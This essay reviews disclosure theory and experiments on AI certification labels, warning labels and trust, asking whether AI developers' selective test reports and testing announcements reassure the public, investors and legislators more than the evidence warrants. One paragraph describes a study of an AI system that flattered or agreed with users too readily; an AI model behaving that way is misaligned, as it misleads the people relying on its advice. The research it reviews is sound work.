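In a simple model, sellers know their product's quality on a scale from 1 to 5, each score is equally common, and sellers can stay silent but can't lie. Buyers at first assume that a silent seller is average, a 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 gain by revealing their score, so they reveal it. Buyers realize that the remaining silent sellers have scores between 1 and 3, and lower their guess to 2. Sellers with a 3 now gain by revealing their score too. The guess then falls to 1.5, sellers with a 2 reveal theirs, and only sellers with a 1 stay silent. Economists call this process unravelling.

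This result depends on buyers drawing the right conclusion at every step. If they never move past their first guess of 3, sellers with a 1 or a 2 can keep their scores hidden indefinitely, and buyers will overrate them by an average of 1.5 points.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, tested the theory in the laboratory. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then had to act on whatever she had learned. Both also stated their beliefs about what the other was doing, so the researchers could see whether mistakes came from a wrong belief or from acting against a correct one.

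Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and on average those expectations were right. Receivers also acted in line with their beliefs, but many were not suspicious enough when a sender kept quiet, so senders profited from silence. This lack of suspicion appeared when receivers did not get repeated feedback.

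The last condition matters for AI because readers of model reports rarely get feedback. A player in a laboratory experiment can learn within an hour that withheld information tends to be bad. But someone who reads that a model did well on seven tests usually doesn't find out how it did on three others that went unreported. She learns this only if an outsider supplies the missing information, as SecureBio did when it disclosed that it had tested GPT-6 Astra for four days.

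Silence is also harder to interpret in AI than in disclosure theory, because a developer may not have run the test or may be withholding information that would help attackers. Suppose developers withhold their hacking results for 60% of safe models, mainly for security reasons, and for 90% of unsafe ones. A reader who was 50% confident that a model was safe should then lower her confidence only to 40% if the results are missing. Under disclosure theory she would assume the worst, which would be unfair to many careful companies.

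A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure advised policymakers to help customers "understand the sound of silence". In AI, a standard checklist such as STREAM would help with this, because if one company can publish a figure safely, a competitor has less excuse for omitting it. California's rule on describing redactions also helps.

### What certification labels do to trust

Most research on public attitudes to AI can't show whether readers draw the conclusions they should. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys, while about 12% used survey experiments. A survey can measure how much people trust AI, but researchers need an experiment to learn how much a particular statement changed that trust.

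The closest experiments test certification labels, which tell ordinary users that an AI system has passed an audit. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 people who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each person chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison) and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. They then read about a real Swiss certificate, the Digital Trust Label, and rated the same systems again as if they had earned it.

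Average trust rose from 49 to 58 in the high-stakes cases and from 67 to 73 in the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the systems rose by about 8 and 5 points, respectively. The effect varied widely between individuals, and the design may exaggerate it. Everyone rated the same systems twice, with questions about the label's benefits in between, so participants could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find. No comparison group rated the systems twice without seeing a label.

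Of the certificate's 35 criteria, 20 concern security and data protection. Nine concern reliability and cover matters such as keeping the service running, but none of the examples that Scharowski and colleagues give sets a minimum for how often the AI must be right. Yet the label made people more willing to rely on AI for decisions such as a medical diagnosis. Some of that trust was earned, because someone who worries about privacy has good reason to feel better about a system that encrypts her data. But some participants warned in interviews that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

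The interviews also suggest that people often misread what a label covers. Eleven of the 12 interviewees understood "security" roughly as the label defined it, but only two correctly understood "fair user interaction". A reader who sees "tested for safety" has far less information than the interviewees had.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether labels work. In a pre-registered online study, *In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change people's trust in AI systems, though trust did rise among those who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but they understood these seals least.

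de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, came to a more positive conclusion. In three experiments, a simple label increased both trust in AI systems and people's intention to use them, and a label that listed the principles behind it did more. The first experiment randomly gave some people a label and others none, which avoids the main problem with the Swiss survey. But its 128 participants were volunteers whom the researchers had reached through social media and direct messages, with an average age of 28, so they may not represent the public. The researchers also found that seeing a labelled system made people trust unlabelled systems less. A well-known tester's name could therefore hurt a careful developer that lacks it, even if the test behind the name was weak.

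The wording of a label may matter less than its presence. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, asked 478 people to read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then to judge AI that helps with planning, parking and steering a car. The two groups differed significantly on 2 of the 13 measures, with people who read about "trustworthy" AI expecting it to be easier to use and more benevolent. If the measures were independent and the wording had no effect, there would be about a 14% chance of two or more significant differences. Both groups read a favourable description, so the experiment can't show how either word compares with no label.

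A likely reason for the mixed results is that people react more to the issuer than to the label. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging the Communication Gap* that research on online shopping seals was also inconsistent. An early study found no effect on trust, while a later one by the same lead researcher found a strong effect. If the issuer matters most, developers gain more from announcing a test by a respected government institute than from awarding themselves a badge. None of these experiments used a statement like "tested by the UK AI Security Institute", so the size of that gain is unknown.

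### What people do with the information

People may report more trust and then behave as before, or the reverse. Erlei and colleagues studied choices directly, in a simulated market. Participants did three kinds of task, including spotting fake hotel reviews. In each round they could do the task themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. The researchers varied how many systems were poor and what participants could see. Depending on their group, participants saw nothing about the systems' quality, each system's accuracy score, or both that score and a score for the quality of its data.

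Without any information, people delegated too little when poor systems were rare and too much when they were common. They learned a little from experience, but not enough to correct this. The over-reliance is more worrying, because people were not cautious enough when caution mattered most.

Although the accuracy score gave only partial information, it led people to avoid poor systems much more often, enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. It changed which systems people relied on, but they didn't delegate more often overall. The benefit shrank when most of the systems were poor. With both scores, people avoided the poor systems but delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, which cost them about 20% of what they could have earned.

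The experiment is good evidence that incomplete disclosure can be useful, but the researchers chose what to disclose and showed the same type of score for every system in the market. A developer who decides which scores to publish could choose a different type for each product. The experiment supports requiring every company to publish the same few figures, but offers little support for letting each company pick its own.

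Caveats may change behaviour less than their writers hope. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a pre-registered experiment in which 2,610 people interacted with an AI system that flattered or agreed with them too readily. Participants saw no label, a notice that they were dealing with an AI, a warning about flattery, or a warning about its effects. The notice made no detectable difference. Both warnings slightly lowered people's moral trust in the system. After the warning about flattery, the average person had less moral trust in it than about 57% of people who had seen no label. The warnings had little effect on how far people followed the system's advice.

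Those warnings were about a system in front of the user, while the UK institute's disclaimers are about tests that most people will never see. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a sentence such as "this evaluation does not certify the model as safe" cancels the reassurance that the institute's name provides.

Experience with an AI system may correct some mistakes that warnings don't. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the company OwnYourAI of an academic study with 644 participants, describes people using an AI system to identify bacterial infestation. A certificate at first made them trust the system more and watch it less closely, but these effects weakened once they had used it.

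That is comforting for a tool whose errors its users can see. It doesn't help with the risks that model reports mostly address, because millions of ordinary conversations would look the same whether or not a chatbot's safeguards could stop someone trying to make a weapon. Unearned reassurance about rare catastrophes can therefore last much longer than unearned reassurance about everyday quality.

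A direct test of safety-washing would combine these designs. Researchers could show people a real announcement, randomly vary what they learned about the evidence behind it, and compare each person's change in confidence with the change the evidence justified. Erlei and colleagues made a similar comparison for delegation, using a model of perfectly rational choice. None of the label experiments did, so they can show that trust rose but not whether it rose too much.

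### Journalists, investors and legislators

Legislators, investors and business customers may be more important audiences than the general public, because they make most of the decisions that unearned reassurance could distort. Legislators may decide that a law isn't needed, investors may put money into a product, and business customers may build on it. Few people read a system card, and most people learn about it from journalists. The label experiments sampled ordinary users, so applying their results to legislators, investors and business customers is guesswork.

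Journalists' published coverage of the American and British tests shows how a modest statement can become stronger as it spreads. It doesn't show what the journalists believed, since an editor may shorten a headline to save space.

Some evidence about people who choose AI systems at work comes from Fischer and colleagues, who interviewed 16 practitioners, most of whom had built or used AI models. They showed the practitioners labels grading a model's accuracy and energy use. The practitioners' trust depended mainly on how usable the label was and how credible its issuer was. They disagreed about whether developers should certify themselves. One compared the label to those on washing machines and called it "Very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". Technical knowledge led this person to question whether the label was true, but checking it would have required access to the developer's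 records.

Investors and insurers have money at stake and can sometimes demand private information, so they ought to be harder to reassure. Brundage and colleagues list both among the groups that need better ways to verify developers' promises. They also urge governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. An insurer convinced by the published documents would have less reason to ask for an exclusion, but it might still ask because it has too little data on past losses to set a price.

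Legislators are the hardest group to judge. Malhotra and his colleagues found in experiments on environmental pledges that modest voluntary programmes made government officials less supportive of regulation. It is unknown whether a testing agreement has the same effect on members of Congress, and the record so far is mixed. Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler proposed mandatory testing in November 2026 even though all five leading American developers were already taking part in the voluntary programme.

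Legislators also respond to voters. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. Support for restrictions such as slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems was lower among people who trusted AI companies more and higher among people who trusted the government more. The survey can't show that trust causes these views, since someone enthusiastic about AI may both trust the companies and dislike regulation. But if trust does contribute to these views, a company that raises it without good evidence will also weaken support for rules.

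Together with Wischnewski and colleagues' result, this suggests that a government tester's name may be most reassuring to the people who would otherwise have pressed for a law. People who trust an institution respond most to its seal, and people who trust the government are the most likely to want AI regulated. The two studies asked different questions of different populations, so this is only a hypothesis, but researchers could test it cheaply.

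### Whether a distrustful public can be reassured

Someone might object that if people already distrust AI companies, they will ignore the announcements and won't gain any confidence that the evidence doesn't support. Some evidence supports this objection. Bullock and colleagues found broad support for regulation in 2023, Wischnewski and colleagues found that seals generally made no difference, and participants in Scharowski and colleagues' study started with fairly low trust in AI for important decisions.

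In the Swiss survey, the certification label raised trust more in the high-stakes cases, where trust was lower to begin with. Starting with less trust did not stop people from being reassured by a label that had little to do with the accuracy of the decision. Part of the difference may be because trust that starts at 67 out of 100 has less room to rise than trust that starts at 49.

Researchers also have a theory about this, the trust tipping point, but accounts of it differ on how labels affect trust in systems that people consider untrustworthy. According to Fischer and colleagues, labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and do less at either extreme, which would support the objection if people regard AI companies as thoroughly untrustworthy. According to *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), the theory is that labels raise trust below a certain level of trustworthiness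 and have no further effect above it. On that account, a distrusted industry has the most to gain from a label.

The objection also assumes that readers whose confidence is low can't have been wrongly reassured. A reader who is 20% confident that a model is safe, hears that the government tested it, and becomes 30% confident is still a sceptic. But if the developer would have announced the testing whatever the result, the whole increase is unearned. Small shifts like this among many readers could matter politically, even if most of them still distrust the company, because they can be enough to stall a bill that was already struggling.

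Readers who have learned to ignore every announcement will also ignore a deep audit that deserves their confidence. Participants in the simulated market made a similar mistake when they had good information about the AI systems and still used them too little. If the public believed nothing, it would avoid unearned reassurance, but careful developers would have little to gain from producing better evidence.
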